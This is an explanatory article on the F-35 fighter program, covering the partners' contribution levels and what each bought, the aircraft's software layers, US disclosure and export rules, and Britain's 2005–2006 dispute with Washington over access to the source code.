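# F-35 partner levels and the disputes over access to the aircraft's source code

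## The aircraft, its software and the rules on sharing it

The F-35 Lightning II is an American stealth fighter, whose shape and materials make it hard for radar to detect. The United States developed it with money from eight partner countries, and twenty countries, including the United States, now fly it or plan to. It comes in three versions: the F-35A uses ordinary runways, the F-35B takes off from a short deck and lands vertically, and the F-35C flies from carriers with catapults. The program began in 1996 as the Joint Strike Fighter, a name that older documents still use. Much of what the aircraft can do in combat depends on its software. None of the foreign partners, including Britain, which paid the most, has received the full source code, the human-readable text that engineers need to understand and change that software. Allied governments and Washington have argued for two decades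 over the refusal to share the code and over how freely a country can use an aircraft whose core software it cannot alter.

### Who builds it and who flies it

Lockheed Martin, an American arms company, won the development contract in October 2001. It gave the center of the fuselage to Northrop Grumman, another American firm, and the rear to Britain's BAE Systems, according to *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In *Finland and Lockheed Martin Celebrate Historic Arrival of First Finnish F-35*, a company release carried by Investing News Network, Lockheed Martin later counted more than 2,100 suppliers in over a dozen countries. It put Europe's share at a quarter of each aircraft by value, so the United States and Europe depend on each other, though unequally.

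A US-led program office manages the F-35 and, according to a June 2026 GAO report, supports the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, the international partners, and the foreign military sales customers. Partners helped pay for development and have a seat in the program at one of three levels, set by how much they paid. Foreign military sales customers buy the aircraft through the US government and have no such seat. Israel and Singapore first joined as security cooperation participants, a status that gave them limited program information without partnership. Both now count as foreign military sales customers.

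Lockheed Martin's *About the F-35* separates the partners from the customers, and Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Lightning II Fast Facts* (2026) gives the planned fleet of each country as of 27 August 2026:

| Standing | Countries and planned aircraft |
|---|---|
| Lead country | United States 2,456 |
| Partners | United Kingdom 138, Italy 115, Australia 100, Canada 88, Netherlands 57, Norway 52, Denmark 43 |
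| Foreign military sales customers | Japan 147, Israel 75, Finland 64, South Korea 60, Germany 35, Belgium 34, Poland 32, Romania 32, Switzerland 30, Czech Republic 24, Greece 20, Singapore 20 |

The F-35 Joint Program Office's *Did you know that there are currently 20 countries in the F-35* (2025) lists the same twenty countries. Turkey, one of the eight original foreign partners, is missing because the United States removed it from the program in 2019. The seven remaining partners plan to buy a total of 593 aircraft. The twelve customers, which never paid to become partners, plan to buy 573, nearly half of the planned foreign fleet.

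According to Lockheed Martin's August figures, twelve of the twenty nations flew the aircraft at home. Finland became the thirteenth when its first two home-based aircraft landed, which Helsinki Times' *First F-35 fighter jets arrive in Finland* dates to 18 September 2026. Germany's first aircraft left final assembly only in August. Lockheed Martin's *F-35 in Action* gives the newest count of deliveries, more than 1,400.

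The fleet will probably keep growing for a long time. D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Approves F-35 Foreign Military Sale to Saudi Arabia*, reported that the State Department had approved a possible sale of 48 F-35As at an estimated $24.3 billion, though approval only permits a sale. In October the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin announced a framework for building 156 aircraft a year for ten more years, with at least 850 of the total going to the American services. Satam (2026), in *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin Reach 10-Year Framework Agreement for 850 F-35s*, pointed out that the framework is not yet a contract, because the parties still have to negotiate numbers and prices, and Congress has to approve and fund it.

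### The layers of software

*Joint Strike Fighter Program* (Department of State, 2014), a memorandum on operational testing between Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, defines the F-35 "air system" as two connected parts, the air vehicle and "autonomic logistics". The air vehicle includes the software it needs to carry out missions and communicate. Autonomic logistics is a support network on the ground that includes maintenance planning, spare parts, training and technical data. A country that buys F-35s depends on software in both the aircraft and the support network.

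All the software on board is built from source code, which engineers write in programming languages that other engineers can read. The source code contains, for example, the rule for deciding that a radar echo and a patch of heat belong to the same object. Anyone who wants to change that rule has to edit the source code.

Before the aircraft can run that text, a program called a compiler must translate it into machine instructions. The result is the operational flight program, the aircraft's core software. Foreign operators receive this compiled form. Compiling discards the names, the explanatory comments and much of the structure that made the original readable. Specialists can recover part of the logic from the instructions with great effort, but they would still be far from a version they could safely edit, rebuild and fly.

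A mission data file is a database of the threats and emitters in a particular region (an emitter is anything that transmits, such as a radar). Crews load it separately from the core software, which uses it to identify what the sensors have detected. Staff at a reprogramming laboratory build and test new files for the F-35 much as a user can add words to a word processor's spelling dictionary without seeing the program's code.

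Crews use the F-35's ground-based maintenance and logistics information system to track parts, record faults and plan repairs. The system also sends data to the United States, a practice several buyers came to dislike. The program is replacing the original system, ALIS, with a successor called ODIN.

Operators receive new core software in packages, often tied to new hardware. Several new weapons depend on the current package, Block 4. GAO noted in 2025 that many Block 4 capabilities need a hardware refresh to work fully, and that the refresh was unfinished. By June 2026 only 22 of 55 planned capabilities had entered service, according to testimony and a GAO report that Helsinki Times summarized. Some Block 4 capabilities need more electrical power and cooling than the present engine provides, and the engine upgrade is due in 2031. Finland expects to install parts of Block 4 during the 2030s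 but can do little to speed up the work.

Published figures for the amount of F-35 code differ by more than a factor of two. The usual one, about 8 million lines, covers the software carried on the aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* for December 2009 gives 18.8 million lines as the total then planned for the program, with about 80 percent complete. It gives this total without dividing it between aircraft and ground. The completed portion was about 15 million lines, nearly twice the onboard figure, when the onboard software was still unfinished. The larger total therefore almost certainly includes code that is not carried on the aircraft, presumably for maintenance, training and testing, unless the two counts define a line very differently. The onboard figure matters more for an ally that wants to change the aircraft's behavior, because even a small edit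 there means checking that nothing else in those 8 million lines has stopped working.

### When a new radar appears

If an unfamiliar type of air-defense radar starts transmitting near an allied F-35, the aircraft's receivers measure the frequency of its pulses, their length and the interval between them. The operational flight program compares these measurements with the entries in the mission data file and finds no good match. The pilot then sees the radar marked as unknown or, worse, misidentified.

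The usual remedy is a new entry in the mission data file. Somebody records the signal, analysts describe it, and a reprogramming laboratory adds the description to the file and tests the result. The squadron then loads the new file. This process doesn't change the core software or require the source code. The ally does need a laboratory, or a share in one, and people who know the signals. Washington offered its partners access to such laboratories in place of the code.

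A more sophisticated radar might vary its pulses in a pattern that the entries cannot express, or copy a civilian ship's radar in every feature that the software measures. A new entry won't help in either case, because the fault lies in how the software measures and compares signals. Lockheed Martin's engineers, working under the program office, have to rewrite that part of the source code, compile and test it, and issue a new operational flight program. A foreign operator can report the problem and ask for the change, but has to wait along with everyone else. If the radar transmits on a frequency that the receivers cannot pick up, changing the source code won't help either, and the aircraft needs new hardware.

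Keeping the threat files separate from the software that reads them suits routine changes, because the files go out of date far more often than the software does. It suits an ally less well when an opponent does something the designers did not foresee, because the ally then depends on American engineers and American priorities.

### Two American gates

Before an ally can receive F-35 software or technical data, the US government must agree to disclose it to that country and then license its export. GAO described both procedures as they stood in 2006.

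The National Disclosure Policy governs the first decision, setting procedures and criteria for releasing classified or sensitive military information to other governments. An interagency committee manages the policy. Its members come from the State Department, the Joint Staff and the armed services, with special members such as the Department of Energy and the Central Intelligence Agency; industry has no seat. The committee delegates some authority to each service, so the Air Force, for example, can settle more routine requests itself. A service can refer requests beyond its authority to the committee, which can grant exceptions to the policy. The committee also surveys the security of foreign governments and their defense industries, so decisions depend on the requesting country as well as on what it requests. A special committee that deals only with stealth, which is central to the F-35's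 design, also reviews requests involving that technology. Some other sensitive technologies get a similar extra review.

The second decision falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR. The Arms Export Control Act lets the president control exports of military goods and services, and presidents have delegated that power to the secretary of state. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls handles the licenses, and the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration reviews applications for technical and security risks. ITAR covers technical data as well as weapons, so an American engineer who emails a controlled drawing to a supplier in the Netherlands is exporting it and needs authorization.

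With eight partner countries and suppliers in many of them, the program needed many export licenses, and officials looked for ways to speed up the process. One arrangement was supposed to clear low-technology, nonsensitive transfers between approved companies in about five days, but GAO found that companies had made little use of it. Under another, the program office had certified 350 requests to share information with foreign firms without a license so that those firms could bid for work. Both arrangements served routine manufacturing, and it seems very unlikely that the core source code would have qualified as nonsensitive.

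A partner's payment entitled it to a proportionate share of program data and technology, but American officials still decided what they could release. GAO reported that because the partners had joined while the aircraft was still being designed, officials dealt with questions of release as they came up during development. A government could therefore commit its money before anyone could tell it exactly what it would be allowed to see. Britain, the Netherlands and Australia joined operational testing under the separate memorandum of 2014, but their personnel could take part in particular test activities only as far as US disclosure laws and policies allowed.

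### What operational sovereignty can mean

The British government said it wanted "operational sovereignty", which meant being able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the aircraft as Britain decides. The phrase does not by itself mean holding the source code, and much of the later argument depended on how much each side took it to include.

On the narrowest reading, it means that a country can fly the aircraft without asking permission. This does not require the source code, because compiled software runs for whoever has the aircraft. But the country must be confident that nobody has built in a way to switch the aircraft off, and inspecting the source code is the most direct way to check.

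A government may also want to choose its own missions and trust the threat information on the cockpit displays. To do both, it needs to control its mission data, or at least have a supplier who will produce the right file quickly and without conditions.

Access to the source code would do very little for maintenance, since a country with all of the code could still have aircraft grounded for lack of parts. Helsinki Times reported that GAO had measured F-35 availability at 44 percent in 2026, while the program office's director, Gregory Masiello, put it at 56 percent by his own measure. Masiello blamed the low availability partly on a maintenance system and a supply of spare parts that had not kept up with the growing fleet.

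A country that wants to upgrade the aircraft with its own missile on its own timetable usually needs a change to the operational flight program. This requires either the source code or an American agreement to do the work. Some governments have negotiated a way to connect their own equipment to the aircraft without opening up the core software, which gives them some freedom to make their own upgrades.

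The greatest freedom would be to rewrite the core software at will. For that, a country would need much more than the source code. It would also need the compilers and other tools, the test laboratories, instrumented aircraft, and engineers who knew the code well enough to change it safely. After its first serious change, its version would no longer match the common one, so with every later American update its engineers would have to merge the two or give up the update.

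## Three levels of partnership and what each payment bought

Britain was the only partner to join the program at Level I, the highest of the three levels. In March 2006 GAO published every partner's cash contribution, together with the number of aircraft that American planners expected it to buy:

| Country | Level | Contribution ($ million) | Share of development cost | Expected purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
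| United Kingdom | I | 2,056 | 5.0% | 150 |
| Italy | II | 1,028 | 2.5% | 131 |
| Netherlands | II | 800 | 1.9% | 85 |
| Turkey | III | 175 | 0.4% | 100 |
| Australia | III | 144 | 0.3% | 100 |
| Norway | III | 122 | 0.3% | 48 |
| Denmark | III | 110 | 0.3% | 48 |
| Canada | III | 100 | 0.2% | 60 |
| All eight partners | | 4,535 | 10.9% | 722 |
| United States | | 36,946 | 89.1% | 2,443 |

The purchase figures were non-binding estimates, and they had little connection to a partner's level. Planners expected Turkey to buy more aircraft than the Netherlands, although the Netherlands paid over four times as much towards development.

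No partner contributed as much as the Pentagon originally sought. According to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), Pentagon guidelines set targets of about 10 percent of the development cost, or $2.5 billion, for Level I; about 5 percent, or $1.25 billion, for Level II; and 1 to 2 percent, or $250 million to $500 million, for Level III. Britain did not have the funds for 10 percent, so the Pentagon's head of acquisition accepted less, and American negotiators obtained concessions on the disposal of project equipment and on sales and transfers to third parties. Because Britain had signed first, the Pentagon then lowered the other targets in proportion. Denmark and Norway each joined for $125 million, half the original Level III minimum.

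### Why other sources give other sums

GAO's table leaves out non-cash contributions. Denmark's $125 million consisted of $110 million in cash and $15 million in the use of equipment: an F-16 and its support equipment for flight tests, and NATO command and control equipment for a study. *Canada Joins Joint Strike Fighter Effort* (Garamone, 2002) put Canada's contribution at $150 million over ten years, which matches the negotiated total that GAO recorded in 2003. The other $50 million was therefore probably not cash.

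In 2003 GAO calculated that the partners were paying 13.7 percent of the development cost, and in 2006 it calculated 10.9 percent. The percentage fell because the estimated cost rose from about $33 billion to about $41.5 billion while the partners' total stayed at $4,535 million. The United States took on the entire increase of roughly $8.4 billion, and under the agreements it could not raise a partner's contribution without that partner's consent. The partners had not helped pay for an earlier rise from $21.2 billion either, because program officials attributed it to American decisions rather than the partners' actions.

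The Pentagon could put some pressure on a partner that refused to pay its fair share of an overrun by offering it worse terms in the next phase or, in the worst case, excluding it from that phase. Partners would also eventually pay more if the overrun raised the price of each aircraft.

Some published sums also cover later phases of the program. Canada's commitment of roughly C$500 million, often cited in Canadian debates, extends over decades of production and support, so it is not comparable with the $100 million in GAO's table.

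### Benefits at each level

The clearest differences between the levels were in staff posts and in the right to use program data. GAO summarized the terms of the agreements as they stood in 2003:

| Standing | Posts in the program office | Permitted use of program data | One-off development charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level I: Britain | 10 | Development work, and future design, manufacture, operation and support of any version | Waived |
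| Level II: Italy | 5 | The same, for the F-35A and F-35B | Waived |
| Level II: Netherlands | 3 | The same, for the F-35A and the older F-16 | Waived |
| Level III: Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark, Canada | 1 each | Work under the development agreements | Waiver to be considered |
| Security cooperation participants: Israel, Singapore | None | None | Not specified |

Every partner had a "national deputy" in the program office, who represented and reported to the country's defense ministry. Britain's deputy answered directly to the program manager, while the others answered to the director for international affairs. Britain had ten staff in the office, including the deputy director of the systems engineering team. A Level III country had one person, who served as national deputy and also sat on the team for command, communications and intelligence systems.

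The number of posts a country held affected what it could learn. Partner staff at every level had equal access to most of a shared database of unclassified documents, which held the majority of the program's papers. Some documents were open only to Americans or to members of the team concerned. A country with one representative could ask other teams for their documents, if the rules allowed their release to that country, but a country with ten was more likely to have someone on the team already. Lockheed Martin kept a separate library of contractor documents, to which partners had limited access under disclosure policy and their technical agreements.

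Partners with the same documents could have different rights to use them. Britain could use program data in future work on any F-35, alone or with others, including design and manufacture. Norway might read many of the same documents, but its development agreement let it use them only in the joint development work. Britain's terms would be far more valuable to a country planning its own modifications, though they covered only data that the United States had agreed to release.

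British officials also helped set the aircraft's requirements and decide when to give up some performance to save money, and the program wrote British military needs into the document that defined what the F-35 had to do. They were involved in the final choice of the company that would develop the aircraft. Level III partners had no direct vote on requirements, although every partner had a representative on the executive committee that oversaw the development phase.

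The remaining benefits were financial. American law provides for a charge on foreign buyers to recover one-off costs such as research and development, but the United States waived this charge for Level I and II partners. Partners could also receive part of any levy on aircraft sold to non-partners, in proportion to what they had paid, though the details were left for later negotiation. At the time, Pentagon officials thought non-partners might buy another 1,500 to 3,000 aircraft. The twelve foreign military sales customers now plan to buy 573, so any levy would apply to far fewer sales than the partners had reason to expect.

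Israel and Singapore each agreed to pay about $50 million over two phases as security cooperation participants. In return, the program would assess whether the F-35 met their requirements, study how to add their own equipment to it, and keep them informed of progress. They could also ask to buy a version of the aircraft, and their payments would give them some priority in delivery. Each paid $75 million less than Denmark but got no post in the program office and no rights to use the data.

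Foreign military sales customers had lower delivery priority than the partners and could expect to pay towards the development costs through the price of the aircraft. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which runs such sales for the US, approved such a charge in 2010, according to its *Nonrecurring Cost (NC) Recoupment Charge* (2010).

### Britain and Denmark compared

Britain paid $2,056 million, about sixteen times Denmark's $125 million, which included help in kind. Britain received ten posts and Denmark one, which works out to about $206 million per British post and $125 million for the Danish one. Based on the fleets then expected, Britain paid $13.7 million per aircraft and Denmark $2.6 million.

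By these crude measures Denmark got the better bargain. Its officer could search the same shared database as the British staff, its firms could bid for the same kinds of work, and it had priority for deliveries over future foreign military sales customers. Britain's additional $1.9 billion bought mostly influence: senior posts, a part in setting requirements, and much wider rights to use the data. Britain was also certain of a waiver that Denmark could only hope for, and had a higher place in the delivery queue.

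Neither payment bought the source code, and whether the difference between them was worth the money depended on what else a country wanted. Britain was designing an aircraft carrier around the F-35, and British officials told GAO that the ship might be unable to carry out its missions if the aircraft arrived late. Early influence over the design and schedule therefore mattered more to Britain than to a country that only needed to replace its F-16s.

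### Work without guarantees

In many earlier joint weapons programs, each government received contracts for its industry in proportion to its payment, a system known as work share. European countries had built the F-16 under license on these terms, which often made the aircraft more expensive. The F-35 program instead adopted what the Pentagon called "best value." Lockheed Martin would choose suppliers by competition as far as practical, and a partner's payment did not guarantee its firms any work.

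Most partners accepted the principle but still expected to get their money back. Some told GAO that political support at home would depend on winning contracts worth about as much as they had paid, or more. Lockheed Martin sent teams to assess what firms in each country could realistically win. In some cases it also signed agreements with governments and suppliers that listed the contracts they could bid for and their possible value. In at least one case it promised a foreign contractor a set amount of work, enough to cover a large part of what that country expected, even though the agreements between governments ruled out guaranteed work. Pentagon officials said they did not know exactly what Lockheed Martin's agreements contained. They supported them as politically necessary, but admitted that they departed from competition and hoped they would not spread.

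Canada did reasonably well in the early competition for contracts. By December 2006, its companies, universities and research institutions had won 154 contracts worth about C$157 million, or US$135 million, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. That was more than Canada's $100 million in cash and slightly less than its full contribution of $150 million. But the comparison makes the deal look better than it was, because firms must spend much of a contract's value on doing the work, and the money goes to them rather than the treasury that paid the contribution.

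Foreign firms also needed American permission to see what they were bidding for. The program had used more than 400 export authorizations in the phase before 2001, and officials expected to need over 1,000 for development. One partner complained that some American companies avoided foreign bidders because of the paperwork and that some of its firms could not get a license in time to bid.

By 2006 the State Department and the Pentagon had approved 46 American and 446 foreign companies to use the fast procedure for routine transfers, but GAO found that only three of the American companies had done so. In 2005 the State Department approved two agreements under the procedure, both submitted in 2004, and sent back the only one submitted in 2005. Many companies preferred ordinary licenses because the fast procedure required costly systems for keeping records and securing data.

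Under the license exemption for bidding, a foreign firm could receive unclassified drawings precise enough to make a part, or a specification from which to design one. The exemption did not cover design methods, engineering analysis or detailed knowledge of manufacturing processes, so a supplier could make a part while learning very little about why Lockheed Martin had designed it that way.

### The production memorandum of 2006

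The three levels applied to the development phase. The nine governments negotiated a single new agreement, the Production, Sustainment and Follow-on Development memorandum, to cover the decades of production, support and upgrades that would follow. Aviation International News' *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* (2006) reported that the memorandum was meant to calm fears, above all in Britain, that the United States would withhold technology the partners needed to maintain and modify their aircraft. The governments signed between 14 November 2006 and 27 February 2007, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Defense* (2013), the official edition. Britain, which had threatened to leave over the source code, signed on 12 December, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD, U.K. sign next stage Joint Strike Fighter agreement*. The F-35 Joint Program Office carries out the memorandum and represents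 the US government under it.

Each of the nine countries has a representative on the governing board, the JSF Executive Steering Board. In the board's *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008), all nine representatives consented in writing to let the Netherlands and the United States change the years in which they would buy some of their aircraft, without changing their totals. The nine included representatives of countries whose own plans stayed the same. Denmark's technical director and a British rear admiral both signed, and the decision did not distinguish between partnership levels.

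The partners had equal seats on the board but did not control contracts equally. Law Insider's *Common use of CONTRACTING PROVISIONS Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause whose terms match those of the production memorandum. Under this clause, the Pentagon does most of the buying, following American law. A partner can add national requirements or name the contractor it wants if it pays the extra cost. Its staff can help plan a purchase and evaluate proposals, but the contracting officer or agency decides whether they may join the negotiations. The Pentagon cannot award a contract on a partner's behalf until the partner has approved the amount.

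The same clause preserved one advantage for partners that had paid a larger share of the development money. They have priority if the program office cannot meet all the partners' orders at once, unless the board decides otherwise. Britain would then come ahead of Denmark, and both would come ahead of any country outside the memorandum, however many aircraft that country wanted.

In other respects the levels mattered much less after 2006. Defense Industry Daily reported that Canada, the smallest cash contributor to development, expected to pay more than C$500 million over 44 years for the new phase. That was several times the sum that had made it a Level III partner. The lasting distinction was between partners and customers. Only partners had seats on the board and first claim on deliveries.

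Leaving the program became harder to justify financially. GAO noted in 2003 that most partners could withdraw from the development phase if their industry did not receive satisfactory work. Under the later commitment, Canada had promised $550 million, which the other partners had built into their plans for development, tooling and other set-up costs, a Canadian defense official said in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He said that if Canada left, it would have to negotiate how much of this it still owed. He could not give a figure but said it "would not be insignificant".

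Under the contracting clause that Law Insider reproduces, a partner that only wanted to cancel an order could ask the Pentagon to end its part of a contract but had to cover the resulting costs. These terms dealt with partners that chose to leave or buy less, whereas Turkey was removed by the United States in 2019.

### Money and access to technology

The partners' payments helped loosen the American rules. The United States agreed to give partners aircraft as similar to its own as disclosure policy allowed, and the Pentagon sometimes sought exceptions to that policy to avoid the cost of developing different versions. Some Pentagon officials told GAO that the program's needs had influenced decisions on releasing technology, though the policy might have been expected to limit the program instead. By January 2006, the committee in charge of disclosure had granted six exceptions for the F-35.

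A partner's payment did not exempt it from the US rules on releasing information. According to GAO, a release had to be consistent with American foreign policy and with American military and security objectives, and it had to benefit the United States. The recipient had to protect the information as well as the United States would, and the release could include no more than its purpose required. A large contribution might help show that a release was in America's interest, but it was not one of the conditions and did not override them.

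The 2014 memorandum on operational testing, in which pilots and crews try out the aircraft under realistic conditions, shows that a higher level did not guarantee closer access. The participants were the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Australia, a Level III partner. Italy was not included, although it was a higher-level partner than Australia and had paid about seven times as much cash towards development.

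The test program began in January 2007 as an agreement between the United States and Britain alone. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Amendment Number 1 to the Memorandum of Understanding* adds both Italy and the Netherlands, so Washington was evidently prepared to include Italy at that stage, and Italy's absence does not show that Washington had turned it away. Australia's inclusion is the stronger evidence, because it shows that a Level III country could join without first paying to move up to Level II.

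Under the 2014 memorandum, published by the Department of State, influence was also only loosely tied to payment. The four countries capped their shared costs at $550.87 million, of which the United States would pay $449.40 million, Britain $44.97 million, the Netherlands $37.50 million and Australia $19 million. Britain and the Netherlands each supplied two F-35s, and Australia supplied none. The United States had two votes on the executive committee and Britain had one. The Dutch delegate had none, even though the Netherlands was paying five-sixths as much as Britain and providing as many aircraft. Britain had been in the test program from the start, which may explain the difference better than its larger payment does.

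Australia did gain a right that its development payment had not bought. Like the other three participants, it could use information from the tests in future work on the design, manufacture, operation and support of any version of the F-35. In 2003 only Britain had held rights that broad over development data. The new rights covered much less information, however, and a country could use only what it received. The participants promised their best efforts to disclose as much as their national policies permitted. Britain had paid $2 billion for development, but the wording that made its part in the tests subject to American disclosure law was the same as Australia's.

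## Britain's threat to withdraw over the source code, 2005–2006

Britain complained about American controls on F-35 technology for years before it threatened to leave the program. In 2004 its defense secretary, Geoff Hoon, wrote to his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, about the dispute. *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*, a Cranfield University paper by Moore, Young, Ito and colleagues (2010), says he referred to an outline agreement on defense technology that the United States had signed in 2002. In 2005 the House of Commons Defence Committee, which scrutinizes the Ministry of Defence, asked for assurances that Britain could maintain and upgrade the aircraft independently. It wanted them before the program was too far advanced, and questioned whether Britain should stay in without them.

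The ministry made a similar case in its industrial strategy that year. It wanted British forces to be able to operate and support the equipment they bought, and to adapt it where necessary. It had found American disclosure policy less suited to joint projects than the policies of its European partners. It denied seeking a commercial advantage for British industry.

### The failed attempt at an ITAR waiver

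Britain had hoped for an ITAR waiver, which would have let it receive much American defense technology without a separate license for each transfer. The Washington Times (2006) reported that the Bush administration had been trying for five years to secure the exemption. Congress never passed the legislation a waiver required, although a Republican source in Congress blamed the Pentagon.

British officers worried that delays would severely restrict F-35 operations, because approval for almost anything linked to American technology could take 20 days or more. Outright refusals seem to have been rare. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that Washington approved 99.8 percent of licenses for transactions with Britain, covering about 8,500 items worth $14 billion. That rate offers limited reassurance, because companies seldom apply for a license they expect Washington to refuse, and the F-35's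 core software could easily be among the exceptions.

A waiver would not have settled the source code dispute, because American officials would still have had to agree to disclose the code before anyone needed a license to export it. Defense Industry Daily's *ITAR Fallout* observed that the F-35 dispute and the wider grievance over ITAR were separate in principle but were merging into one complaint. By then, senior ministry officials had told the Sunday Times that they had been instructed to find alternatives for projects affected by American restrictions, including the F-35.

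### Drayson's testimony

Lord Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, took the complaint to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 14 March 2006. He told the senators that operational sovereignty was of "paramount importance", as FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reported. He said Britain had to be able to integrate, upgrade, operate and sustain the aircraft "as we see fit and without recourse ...". Britain also had to decide for itself whether the aircraft was "fit to fight". If it lacked the information and technology to do so, he said, he would not sign the production memorandum and Britain would not buy the aircraft.

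The senators had met to discuss the F136, a second engine for the F-35 that General Electric and Rolls-Royce were developing and the Pentagon wanted to cancel, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Committee Hearings* (2006). Drayson's threat to withdraw concerned only technology. FlightGlobal reported that he criticized the Pentagon for not consulting Britain about the engine but said Britain would not leave the program because of it.

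Rear Admiral Raydon Gates, the head of Australia's defense staff in Washington, also warned Congress that Australia would not join the next phase without guaranteed access to the data and technology it needed to operate and support the aircraft. Gates asked for less than Drayson, since operating and supporting an aircraft need not include upgrading it or adding new weapons.

Lockheed Martin briefed Drayson after the hearings, and he asked the US government for a written assurance by June, when the draft memorandum was due. Kenneth Krieg, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, indicated the next day that the government planned to respond by then. Tom Burbage, who ran the program at Lockheed Martin, called the issue more emotional than factual. He said no partner's companies had struggled to do their assigned work because of the restrictions, though he admitted licensing was cumbersome. He added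 that Britain would not receive aircraft until 2014 and that the United States did not release technology so far in advance.

Burbage's last point explains why Britain wanted a promise in 2006. By the time Washington decided what to release, Britain would already have signed, and a threat to leave would be much less effective.

### What Britain wanted the technology for

Press reports differed on how much of the software Britain wanted. The Washington Times reported that it wanted full access to the aircraft's critical computer codes. *U.S., U.K. Deadlock Over Stealth Project* (Hammer, 2006), an Associated Press report, described a much narrower demand for "specific software codes and weapons systems". In the testimony that reporters quoted, Drayson asked for "information and technology" and did not name the source code, so the United States could satisfy his stated demand without handing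 over the code.

Burbage told Warwick, a reporter for the magazine Flight International, that the ministry worried most about what it called urgent operational requirements, changes that forces need quickly because of what they meet in combat. Britain had made more than 40 such upgrades to the Harrier II, the jump jet that its F-35s would replace. Burbage said that all but a handful had helped the Harrier work with American forces, which the F-35 would do from the start because both countries would fly it. If he was right, Britain would need far fewer urgent changes than its record with the Harrier suggested. But the remaining handful could matter most for sovereignty, because Britain would have wanted them for reasons that the United States did not share.

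Britain had also bought design authority for the Harrier II, the right and responsibility to approve changes to its design. Burbage said Britain did not plan to do the same for the F-35. If he was right, Britain was not asking for full control over the aircraft's design even at the height of the dispute.

Defense Industry Daily argued that engineers would need the source code to correct many faults and might need it to add new weapons. If Britain did not have the code, Washington could in effect veto a new British weapon. The Defence Committee said that Britain could not accept an aircraft it was unable to operate independently of the United States. Moore and colleagues add that Britain could not depend on an American maintenance team for every repair or modification.

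American officials had reasons to refuse that did not depend on distrust of Britain. Defense Industry Daily wrote that it could be disastrous if even parts of the code reached a hostile country. It also suggested that Americans did not want foreign companies to copy the software into their own products, and noted that policing such copying would be intrusive and difficult.

### Who said "switched off"?

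Press reports from March 2006 also contain the claim that the Americans could "switch off" British F-35s. Webster (2006), in *vnunet*, wrote that Drayson had made the claim to the Daily Telegraph. Two days earlier, The Washington Times had used almost the same words without attributing them to anyone. EU Referendum's *Biff, bam…!!* (2006), a post on a blog that opposed European defense integration, collected Drayson's remarks from the Telegraph, The Times and the Financial Times, but those remarks do not include the phrase.

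Drayson may have said it in an interview, but it seems more likely that one publication, summarizing another, attributed a journalist's explanation of the danger to him. The Washington Times did not describe any mechanism for switching off the aircraft or offer evidence that one existed. The phrase is good evidence of what people in Britain feared in 2006, but not of how the aircraft was built.

### The promise of 26 May

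President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair addressed the dispute at a meeting in Washington in May. Bush and Blair (2006), in *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair*, agreed that Britain would have "the ability to successfully operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the aircraft. The wording is close to Drayson's, but not identical:

| Drayson's testimony, 14 March | Joint statement, 26 May |
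|---|---|
| Integrate | No equivalent |
| Upgrade | Upgrade |
| Operate | Operate |
| Sustain | Maintain |
| No equivalent | Employ |
| "as we see fit and without recourse to others" | "such that the UK retains operational sovereignty" |

Two of the differences favored Washington. The statement omitted "integrate", the word that most clearly covered fitting British weapons, although "upgrade" could be read to include it. It also omitted Drayson's insistence on acting without recourse to others. It promised operational sovereignty without defining it, so an arrangement in which American engineers changed the software at Britain's request could arguably satisfy it. The words "source code" do not appear in the text. Both governments also committed to protecting the aircraft's sensitive technologies, which gave American officials a ground for withholding some of them. They said they were still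 working out the details.

American officials interpreted the promise generously in public. They said Britain could make its own adaptations without calling in American technicians, according to AFP's *Bush, Blair resolve dispute over Joint Strike Fighter* (2006). The ministry was more cautious and told Warwick that there was "still some way to go", and the two sides were still discussing eight points.

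The statement did not remove the need for export licenses either. Flight International expected that Lockheed Martin would still have to apply for a license whenever it transferred technology for production or support, but that an agreement between the governments should guarantee approval. If the approvals came quickly, this would have given Britain much of what it had wanted from an ITAR waiver, at least for this aircraft.

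### From principles to signature

Krieg and Sir Peter Spencer, the ministry's head of procurement, signed a statement of principles in July, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* (2009). Officials expected to follow it by November with classified annexes that set out the procedures and understandings for specific technologies. The public could therefore read the statement but not the annexes, which would cover practical questions such as which data Britain would receive and what it could change by itself.

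Britain had some support in Congress. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2007, Congress said that the Pentagon should share F-35 technology with Britain as far as both countries' national security allowed. Moore and colleagues quote the clause, which expressed only the "sense of Congress" and so did not oblige the Pentagon to release anything.

By early December Drayson still lacked the assurances he wanted. The Defence Committee reported on Friday 8 December that it remained uncertain whether the United States would hand over the sensitive information. It called for an assurance by the end of the year or, failing that, work on a "plan B" to buy other aircraft. Moore and colleagues quoted an unnamed ministry official as saying that if Britain could not trust the Americans on this, it would have to ask what else it should be doing with them in defense.

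Four days later Drayson signed the memorandum in Washington with Gordon England, the deputy defense secretary. *UK signs deal on Joint Strike Fighter* (Cornwell, 2006) reported that Drayson had received assurances "within the last 24 hours" that Britain would have an unbroken British chain of command over its aircraft, and would not need US Air Force personnel aboard its carriers to have operational sovereignty. This was a real gain for a country that wanted to choose its own missions, but British command could still leave American engineers as the only people able to change the aircraft's software.

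Drayson also said that he had the assurances on technology transfer he needed to sign. Flight International described operational sovereignty as including the ability to modify the aircraft to meet national requirements. Jon Schreiber, who directed the program's international work, told the magazine that he saw no problem in meeting Britain's requirements and that the documents reflected this. He added that a few things remained to be done in mid-2007. Britain signed with this work unfinished, and Drayson declined the same day to rule out a back-up plan.

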